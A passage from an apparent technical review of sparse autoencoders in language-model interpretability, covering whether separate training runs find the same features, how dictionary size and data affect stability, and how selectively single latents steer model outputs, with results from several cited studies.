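When these conditions hold, the differences between the two SAEs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The three-atom dictionary fails the approximate RIP if some activations use d₁ with d₂ and others use d₁ with d₃, because the three atoms are linearly dependent.

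The proof is geometric. Each set of k active atoms spans a flat patch in activation space. If both SAEs reconstruct the data accurately and the data fill each patch, then each patch in one SAE must nearly coincide with a patch in the other. Two patches that share exactly one atom meet in a line along that atom's direction. For example, when two atoms are active at a time, the patches are planes, and two planes in three-dimensional space meet in a line.

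Nelson and colleagues corrected the theorem after publication was agreed. While using GPT-6 Astra to help check the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak. The proof needs varied examples that use the same active set in both SAEs, but the original assumption applied to only one SAE at a time. The stronger assumption in the list fixes this, although they have not formalised that step in Lean.

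### Artificial data and Pythia-160M

Nelson and colleagues tested the changes on artificial data with 4,096 true atoms and on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, both with 768 dimensions. The Pythia SAEs had 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time. After matching the latents of separate runs, they measured code overlap, which is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

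| SAE | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| With multistep encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

In the artificial column, the atoms have independent random directions. When the atoms were clustered, the full model's overlap was 0.873. On Pythia, two runs with an overlap of 0.398 share about 23 of the 40 active latents on a typical token, and two runs with an overlap of 0.631 share about 31.

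Dictionaries can be stable when codes are not, as the artificial data show most clearly. AbsTopK's dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.935 between runs, but the code overlap was only 0.487. When Nelson and colleagues computed codes from the same dictionaries with a standard sparse coding algorithm, the overlap rose to 0.914, so the SAE's encoder caused most of the disagreement. Top-K's very low overlap is less informative because the artificial features have both positive and negative strengths, which suits AbsTopK.

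On Pythia, the multistep encoder had the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest overlap. The sparse coding algorithm did worse than the SAE's own encoder for every variant, so a weak encoder can't be the main problem there. The overlap penalty raised the stability of the algorithm's codes from 0.398 to 0.472 but made the SAE's own codes less stable. Only AbsTopK clearly improved stability on Pythia. Its latents didn't predict labelled concepts any better, since all four variants had an accuracy of about 0.91.

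Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability mainly to training difficulties, though they add that the dictionaries may be too small. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations are not sums of 40 atoms from any fixed list, in which case many different dictionaries could approximate them about equally well. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Assumptions that real activations may not meet

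With 40 active latents, the theorem limits reconstruction error to less than 1% of the length of the largest activation, even if the atoms never overlap. Nelson and colleagues scale their inputs to length 1, so their average squared error of 0.148 on Pythia corresponds to a typical error of about 38%. The best model on artificial data also exceeded the limit, with a squared error of 0.001, or a typical error of about 3%, yet its codes were almost identical across runs. Codes can therefore be stable when the theorem doesn't apply, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the SAEs trained on Pythia.

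The assumption about varied strengths may also fail. It rules out latents that are simply on or off, and activations that vary in fewer than k ways. Nelson and colleagues consider these cases pathological, but such cases might be common in a Top-K SAE because it uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a word with a complicated meaning.

Hierarchies violate the requirement that two active sets have only one atom in common. If a "short" latent is active only when a "starts with S" latent is, any two sets that contain the first also share the second. But the requirement applies to the latents that the SAE learns, and absorption removes the conflict by turning off "starts with S" on the word "short". Two runs could therefore meet all the theorem's conditions and agree on a dictionary in which the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short".

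## Do separate training runs find the same features?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start training from random weights, so researchers can train one again with a new seed and compare the two dictionaries without labels. If the activations and the training objective determine the feature directions, both runs should find the same ones. Locatello and colleagues had already found that the seed explained much of the variation among their VAEs. Nelson and colleagues found that SAEs with similar dictionaries can still produce different codes. Most of the studies below compare dictionaries rather than codes.

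### Matching latents across runs

Latent 12 in one run has no special relation to latent 12 in another, because reordering the latents doesn't change an SAE's output. Researchers therefore have to pair the latents first, usually by the cosine similarity of their atoms, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. One-to-one matching gives every latent a different partner and makes the total similarity as high as possible. Many-to-one matching gives each latent its nearest neighbour in the other run, even if several latents end up with the same one. The two methods can disagree, as in this small example:

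| | Run B, latent 1 | Run B, latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Run A, latent 1** | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| **Run A, latent 2** | 0.80 | 0.40 |

One-to-one matching pairs the latents in order because their similarities then total 1.35, compared with 1.10 for the other pairing. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, only the first pair qualifies. Many-to-one matching pairs both latents in run A with latent 1 in run B. The choice of method seems to matter little in practice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found almost the same share of matched latents with either method.

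A cosine cutoff of 0.7 is common. This is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. But directions up to 45.6 degrees apart also pass. Suppose one run found perpendicular directions for "cat" and "car", and another found the blends "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". Each blend has a cosine of 0.707 with one of the original directions, so every latent would count as matched.

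### Two opposing results

Paulo and Belrose trained two Top-K SAEs on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose matched latents between the two SAEs, once by their atoms and once by their encoder directions (the rows of W). They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

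With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a given run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to describe. For example, a language model described one as responding to definite articles and similar words in legal text, and this description scored 0.91 out of 1 for predicting where the latent was active, compared with an average of 0.72. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, but not the definitive list of features the model uses.

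Earlier work had reported more agreement between runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that SAE training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier reports of over 90% overlap in GPT-2 came from smaller dictionaries and from ReLU SAEs. In their own tests, ReLU SAEs also agreed more across seeds than Top-K SAEs did.

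Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should routinely measure it. They match atoms one-to-one between runs and report the average cosine similarity, a version of the mean correlation coefficient. The two studies used the same language model but differed in most other respects.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
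|---|---|---|
| Activations from Pythia-160M | Sixth feedforward layer | Residual stream, layer 8 |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Directions compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Measure | Share of latents above 0.7 | Average cosine |
| Top-K result | 42% | 0.82 |

Song and colleagues tried several sparsity levels for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest agreement. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, their best Top-K SAEs scored 0.79.

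An average cosine of 0.80 is compatible with different shares of matching latents. With a cutoff of 0.7, the share would be 100% if every pair had a cosine of 0.80, but 75% if three quarters of the pairs were identical and the rest had a cosine of 0.20. About 83% of Song and colleagues' Top-K pairs on Pythia had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% could pass a cutoff of 0.7. The true share may be well above 42%, in which case the choice of measure explains only part of the gap. The smaller dictionary probably raised agreement too, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. The shorter training can't explain the higher agreement, because they also found that overlap rises with training.

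The studies' results also differ on which SAEs are more consistent. ReLU SAEs were the least consistent in Song and colleagues' comparison on Pythia, with an average cosine of 0.47, possibly because more of their latents were dead or nearly dead. There is no reason to expect a dead latent's atom to match one in another run.

### Which latents come back?

Comparing two runs can't show whether an unmatched latent is rare across runs or just missing from the second one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-K SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and K = 64. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They used many-to-one matching, but one-to-one matching selected nearly the same latents.

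On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They report slightly different figures for this set-up in different places: 45% to 52% of latents were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable. The rest, roughly two in five, fell between the two thresholds.

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To test whether unstable latents mattered less only because they were rarer, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency. This still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable latents.

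Stable and unstable latents also seemed to respond to different kinds of text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one to the phrase "no longer". Song and colleagues found the same link between stability and frequency in Pythia, where average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

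These results make instability less worrying when the goal is to explain most of a model's behaviour, but they are less reassuring when the goal is to find a rare but important concept, because a latent with little average effect can still matter a great deal on the few tokens where it is active.

### Recovering a subspace without its directions

Two runs can disagree about every direction in a subspace while agreeing exactly on the subspace. Suppose the atoms in run A include four perpendicular directions, and run B has these four instead, written in run A's coordinates:

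(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½).

Run B's atoms are also perpendicular and have length 1, and they span the same four-dimensional space as run A's. But every atom in run A has a cosine of ½ or −½ with every atom in run B, so none of them match. An activation of (2, 0, 0, 0) has strengths 2, 0, 0 and 0 in run A, and 1, 1, 1 and 1 in run B. The squared strengths sum to 4 in both runs.

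A researcher would get the same result from either run when measuring how much of an activation lies in this subspace, or when removing that part, but the meaning of a single latent would depend on the run. If the data usually contained only one of run A's features at a time, sparsity would favour run A's directions. The ambiguity about single latents should therefore persist only where the data do not clearly favour one set of directions.

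Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The effective rank of a group of atoms, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which they spread, was 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions for unstable atoms and about 80% for equally large sets of stable ones. The main directions of the unstable atoms in one run also described those in another run well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one run worked almost as well on other runs.

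In a follow-up experiment with artificial 32-dimensional data, 80 features had general directions and 20 were confined to a single plane. Sparse autoencoders recovered the 80 features almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. The recovered plane was still more similar between runs than chance would predict.

This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it for language models. The unstable atoms in GPT-2 still spread over some 450 to 500 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would contain more than half of the squared length of a typical vector. In the artificial example, the reappearance rate of 25% suggests that the learned atoms were partly outside the plane, because twenty atoms scattered around it would almost always include one within 45 degrees of any given direction in it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge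 that other mechanisms may cause some of the instability. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared whole feature spaces instead of single latents and also found limited agreement. SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with different seeds had an average similarity of 0.376, where identical SAEs score 1.

Researchers can also use agreement across runs to build a dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It was more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations about as well. During that training, however, some latents moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

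### Does more data help?

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. It used Paulo and Belrose's criterion for shared latents, and also reported how often the encoder and decoder weights matched a latent to the same partner, regardless of their cosine similarity. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

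| Tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

After training on 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE already preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference SAE did, with an average difference of 0.007 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it shared only 2% of its latents with the reference. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE has found reproducible features.

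The experiment varied the amount of data, so it doesn't show how well two 500-million-token runs with different seeds would agree. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give have the same index in both SAEs, such as latent 2782 in each. Such matches would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights, which would tend to increase agreement.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied both the seed and the amount of data, from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off near 8%, while the share of stable latents kept rising, but more and more slowly. More data seems to help, but it didn't remove the instability in that set-up. Ghosh and colleagues proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features if, among other conditions, the best solution is unique up to reordering. The remaining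 instability is consistent with this theorem, because more data can't guarantee a unique solution.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if every run with 16,384 latents agreed, a larger dictionary might contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved.

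Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction changed. Some latents improved it because they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same information, so adding them counted it twice. Latents tended to improve the reconstruction if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller SAE. When the latents that made it worse instead replaced similar ones in the smaller SAE, the reconstruction usually improved and used fewer active latents.

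Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, so they may be combinations, like the earlier "past-tense question" atom. For example, a small SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two active at a time, while a larger one can use nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first to look for such combinations. It broke down a latent for "Einstein" into directions that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows that some latents can be described in terms of simpler ones, though it doesn't show that the language model itself builds "Einstein" from these parts. They recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

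The effect of dictionary size on agreement between seeds is less clear than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Runs can also produce different features because the SAEs have spare latents. In one test, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data made from 80 features. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 between the true features and their best matches, but only 0.77 between runs. The 80 spare latents could differ between runs without affecting the first score, so low agreement doesn't always mean that an SAE has missed the true features.

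### SAEs on untrained models

An SAE can find describable latents even in an untrained language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the latents' automatic descriptions and the SAEs' reconstructions scored about as well as those for trained models. This is probably because a random transformer still passes on information about which token it has received, so a latent can respond to a particular word.

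Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their stability test on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The share of stable latents fell sharply at a wide range of cosine cutoffs, but many latents still received high description scores. In this case, agreement between seeds distinguished the trained model from the random one, which the description scores could not do. The drop is fairly strong evidence that the stable latents in the trained GPT-2 depend on something the model learned.

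### When every run makes the same mistake

Runs that share their data, architecture and loss also share any errors that these cause, such as absorption, so comparing seeds can't reveal them.

Choosing an SAE for its consistency could make such errors more likely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable. With an average of 62 latents active, 0.3% of their latents were unstable, compared with 9.8% for Top-K SAEs with 64 active. But the ReLU SAEs explained 83% of the variance in the activations, against 89% for the Top-K SAEs, and the L1 penalty is known to favour combined and absorbed features. Reducing K from 80 to 32 in the Top-K SAEs lowered the unstable share from 11.8% to 5.3%, but also worsened reconstruction.

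Song and colleagues' most consistent Top-K SAEs on Pythia had K = 20, the lowest value they tried. On Gemma-2-2B, consistency was highest at K = 80, well below the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest for that model, although the right value may vary between layers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that overly sparse SAEs mix features systematically, so separate runs could easily reproduce the same mixing. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean that K is too low.

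## Do disentangled features change one concept at a time?

Changing a latent that reappears in every training run could still affect several concepts. Researchers test this by steering a language model, which means shifting an activation along a chosen direction to change the model's behaviour. Steering one latent corresponds to a latent traversal in a VAE.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a common method for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It sets latent j to a chosen value α, decodes the edited code, and adds back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the edited latent cancels, which leaves

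x′ = x + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ,

where dⱼ is the latent's atom. The language model then continues its computation from x′ instead of x.

In a traversal, the VAE's decoder turns the edited code into a picture, and training adjusted the decoder and the code together. An SAE's decoder only produces another activation, which the language model's remaining layers turn into text. Those layers were trained before the SAE, and the usual SAE loss doesn't reward atoms for having separate effects on them.

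A latent can therefore detect one concept perfectly and still change two when steered. In the earlier example, "cat" had the direction (1, 0) and "happy" had (0.6, 0.8). A latent with encoder weights (1, −0.75) responds only to "cat". If a later layer measures "happy" with the weights (0, 1.25), adding the "cat" atom (1, 0) leaves that measurement unchanged. If the layer uses the weights (0.6, 0.8) instead, adding the same atom raises the measurement by 0.6, even though the SAE is identical. Scores such as DCI evaluate what the encoder computes, but the effect of steering depends on the atoms and every layer after them.

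### Four concepts with known labels

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, applied both kinds of test to the same SAEs. They used a grammar to generate 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled with four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

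For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

Some versions of the training data were constructed so that positive sentiment was more common in science sentences, with correlations of up to 1. The test sentences had no such correlation, so a latent for the blend "positive science" would predict either concept well in the correlated training data but less well in the test data.

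They trained several types of SAE on activations from the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and also tested public SAEs trained on ordinary text. For comparison, they trained linear probes with the concept labels. To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), they chose the latent that correlated best with each concept value in the training data and measured its correlation in the test data.

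The probes scored far higher than any SAE. The best method without concept labels was the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from differences between texts. Most methods, including the probes, got worse once the training correlation passed 0.5, but the SSAE's score stayed steady until the correlation reached 1, when the data can't separate the two concepts without further assumptions. When Mueller and colleagues correlated past tense with passive voice instead, Top-K SAEs were the best unsupervised method, so the ranking depends on the concepts.

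The DCI scores were more encouraging: disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of SAE, but completeness was low. Most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. To see how many, the researchers trained probes that could use only k latents. The probes generally kept improving substantially until they had at least ten latents, even though the concepts were simple ones such as past tense.

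ReLU SAEs were an exception, because their probes were still improving at 10 to 50 latents. These SAEs were hardly sparse, with 41% to 50% of their latents active on average, so they are a poor test of the effects of sparsity. The Top-K SAEs and SSAEs were much sparser.

### Steering one latent at a time

High disentanglement suggests that steering a latent should change only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues chose one latent for each of the eleven concept values. To choose them, they trained probes on the language model's final layer and estimated each latent's contribution to a probe's output by multiplying the latent's activation by the gradient of that output. They then set each chosen latent to five times its highest value in the training data and measured how the probes' outputs changed.

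Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in the log-odds of concept value j after steering the latent chosen for value i. The two measures are

selectivity of latent i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

independence of value i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|.

Both sums cover only the values of other concepts, since making a sentence more positive should also make it less negative. Selectivity is high if a latent affects little besides its own concept, and independence is high if few other latents affect that concept. Neither measure has an upper limit, and a value of 1 means the intended effect equals all the unintended effects combined.

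The table gives the averages for training correlations of 0.1 and 0.9.

| SAE and correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ReLU, 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Top-K, 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Top-K, 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| SSAE, 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
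| SSAE, 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

A latent with a selectivity of 0.30 has unintended effects that add up to 3.3 times its intended effect. The latent for "science" has seven values outside its own concept, so at this selectivity it would affect each of them, on average, nearly half as much as it affects "science".

Some latents were much more selective. The most selective latent in each row scored between 0.61 and 2.74. The highest score came from the SSAE with the unusual average of 0.62. If that average covers all eleven values, it would be about 0.41 without this latent. Stronger correlation in the training data did not generally make steering less selective.

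Steering did have the intended effect. When the "science" latent of a Top-K SAE was raised, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about a girl with a congenital heart defect. Each final-layer probe was accurate for its own concept and at chance for the others, so the unintended effects probably don't come from probes that respond to the wrong concept.

However, the experiment may exaggerate how common such effects are in practice. Five times a latent's highest value is a very large change, which could push the activation outside the range where the probes are reliable. The measures also count some effects twice, because a latent that disturbs tense usually changes the scores for both "past" and "present". The test is still good evidence that a high DCI disentanglement score does not guarantee selective steering.

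### Effects that add up without being selective

Mueller and colleagues also steered pairs of latents together. They predicted the joint effect by adding the two separate effects and compared this prediction with the actual change. The R² ranged from 0.93 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match. They call this property disjointness and interpret it as evidence that the latents act on separate subspaces.

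A small example shows how effects can add up exactly even when neither latent is selective. Suppose steering has these effects on the log-odds:

| Steered | Past tense | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | +3 | +2 |
| Latent 2 | +1 | +4 |
| Both | +4 | +6 |

The bottom row is the exact sum of the other two, so R² would be 1, even though each latent changes both concepts. Additivity means that steering one latent doesn't alter the effect of steering the other, whereas selectivity requires the unintended effects to be small.

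Additivity is also weak evidence for separate subspaces. If the later layers respond linearly, the effects of any two directions add up, even if the directions are identical. The high R² therefore seems to show mainly that the rest of the model responds almost linearly to these changes. It may show even less for the SSAEs, because Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, where the probes also measure the effects. If they steered that same layer, the effects on a linear probe had to add up. The middle-layer results are more informative, because several non-linear layers lie between the steered activation and the probe. ReLU SAEs on Gemma had the lowest values, 0.93 and 0.94 for the science domain, so perfect additivity was not guaranteed at the middle layer.

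Because the effects add, a researcher can combine latents to cancel side effects. In the example, raising latent 1 by 0.4 and lowering latent 2 by 0.2 changes past tense by 3 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.2 = 1 and positive sentiment by 2 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.2 = 0, so the combination is a direction that changes tense but not sentiment. Finding this direction requires measuring each latent's effect on both concepts, so the method can't remove side effects on concepts that nobody has labelled.

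### Learning from differences between texts

Unselective steering might result from SAEs learning the wrong directions. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, designed the SSAE to recover the right ones. For each pair of texts, it subtracts one text's activation from the other's and reconstructs the difference from a few latents.

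One example from the SSAE paper pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase combines five concepts, but only the description, colour and texture differ. If each phrase's activation is a sum of concept directions, subtracting one activation from the other cancels "round" and "frame", and the SSAE has to represent only the three changes.

Sparse changes can distinguish the true axes from rotated ones, as with the image pairs discussed earlier. Suppose two concepts vary, and three kinds of pair are equally common. The table gives the number of coordinates that change when each rotated axis mixes the two concepts.

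| What differs in the pair | True axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first concept | 1 | 2 |
| Only the second concept | 1 | 2 |
| Both, by unrelated amounts | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.33 | 2 |

If the SSAE may use at most 1.33 latents per pair on average, it can't use the rotated axes. Joshi and colleagues prove that an SSAE recovers the direction of every varying concept, up to order and scale, under these main conditions:

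- The activation is a linear function of the concepts.
- The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent.
- The changes in different pairs together cover every varying concept.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes in all the other varying concepts.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.
- The SSAE has one latent per varying concept, and its sparsity limit equals the true average number of changes.

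The fourth condition fails if two concepts always change together. It can hold even if nearly all the concepts change in each pair. With three concepts, for instance, it is enough that each combination of two sometimes changes without the third. The condition also allows the concepts to be correlated.

The second condition means that there can be no more varying concepts than dimensions. The total number of concepts can be larger, because any concept that stays fixed within every pair cancels. This can avoid the problem of superposition, but a concept counts as varying if it differs in even one pair. Joshi and colleagues suggest that in practice people could pair prompts from a dataset at random. In a varied dataset, almost every concept would then differ in some pair, so the varying concepts could again outnumber the dimensions. The guarantee therefore seems most useful for collections that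 vary only a limited set of concepts.

Joshi and colleagues tested SSAEs on final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The next table gives some of the Gemma MCC scores. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs trained on general text.

| Dataset | SSAE | Gemma Scope | Top-K SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a word | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
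| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The SSAE had the highest score among the unsupervised methods on every dataset. Its advantage was largest on the correlated concepts, where each pair changed at most one of the two concepts, a setup that suits the method especially well. On the four datasets of real text, its advantage over Gemma Scope was smaller, and on refusal it was well within the variation between runs. Linear probes scored higher than the SSAE on all four.

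SSAEs also steered more accurately. On pairs that differed in one concept, adding the SSAE's direction to the first activation brought it closer to the second than the other methods' directions did, particularly when the concepts were correlated or changed together. An "English to French" direction learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects, where ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. Joshi and colleagues then took a gender direction from the SSAE trained on Bias in Bios, a set of biographies. When Gemma continued prompts about professions associated with men, such as CEO of a tech startup, this direction increased the number of female pronouns at a lower steering strength than Gemma Scope's did.

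These results support the theory, but they test only part of the problem, because at the final layer almost none of the language model remains to create side effects. Better identification of the concepts, as measured by MCC, generally went with better steering, but not reliably. When Joshi and colleagues gave the SSAE more latents than varying concepts, steering improved while MCC dropped substantially. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, SSAEs had the best MCC on the first pair of correlated concepts, but on Gemma their steering was about as unselective as that of other SAEs.

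### Methods that train on labels

Researchers can also use labels to find directions that change only one concept. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *RAVEL*, a benchmark of facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city, for example, has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

The test copies part of one city's activation into another's. While the model processes "Paris is in the continent of", the researcher replaces the supposed continent feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. After the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be French. Two scores measure this:

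- The cause score is the share of questions about the target attribute whose answer changes to the new value.
- The isolation score is the share of questions about other attributes whose answer stays the same.

The disentanglement score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on cities and other entities that they had not used to find the features, and separately on new sentence templates.

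| Method | New templates | New entities | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6% | 60.1% | Correct answers after a swap, for all attributes |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 57.3% | 56.5% | Correct answers after a swap, for the target attribute |
| Adversarial probe | 50.9% | 48.8% | Attribute values |
| SAE | 46.8% | 48.6% | None |
| Replace the whole activation | 39.5% | 40.5% | None |
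| PCA | 39.1% | 39.5% | None |

PCA and SAEs, though listed as using no labels, needed some to select features because neither method identifies which concept each direction represents. DAS learns a subspace by training on the swaps. Its multi-task version also penalises changes to other attributes, which accounts for its better scores. A DAS feature for "continent" changed the time zone 62% of the time, but the multi-task version separated the two much better.

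The SAE scored slightly worse than making no edit. An unedited model would score about 50%, because no target answer would change but all the others would stay correct. The SAE probably fell below this because Huang and colleagues did not add back its reconstruction error, so the edit also damaged unrelated information. Later steering methods avoid this problem, so the result is weak evidence about current SAEs.

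Even the five supervised methods all struggled to separate country from language and latitude from longitude, but language and continent could be separated. This may reflect how the model stores the facts. A change of country should usually change the language too, so perfect isolation isn't always the right goal. The attributes became easier to separate in later layers. For "country", the isolation score of multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

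*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) reports better results for SAEs on a narrower task. GPT-2 Small has to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model relies on three attributes: the name that appears once, the repeated name, and which of them comes first.

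They built a supervised dictionary from these attributes. The direction for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. To change Mary to Alex, they subtracted the direction for Mary and added the one for Alex. To test this edit, they replaced the original activation with one from a sentence that contained Alex, and checked whether the edit produced the same next word as the replacement.

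An SAE may represent "Mary" with several latents that are active in different contexts, so Makelov and colleagues didn't require it to have the same directions. Each edit could remove one active latent and add one from the target sentence, and they chose the pair that brought the activation closest to the target. An SAE with a separate latent for every combination of the three attributes could pass this test by replacing everything at once. To detect this, they also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

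ReLU SAEs were much worse than the supervised dictionary. Top-K SAEs and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, were competitive with it. They did best when the researchers could choose any active latents, and less well when the researchers had to choose latents whose activity matched the attribute. SAEs with random, untrained atoms did much worse, so the learned directions mattered.

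This is good evidence that SAEs can separate concepts well enough to edit them one at a time, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The successful SAEs were trained only on sentences from this task, and the Top-K version used three active latents, the same as the number of attributes. ReLU SAEs trained on general text did even worse than ReLU SAEs trained on the task.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

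A poor steering result may also mean that the researcher chose the wrong latent. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering with 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model rated each steered response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by inserting the concept into nonsensical text.

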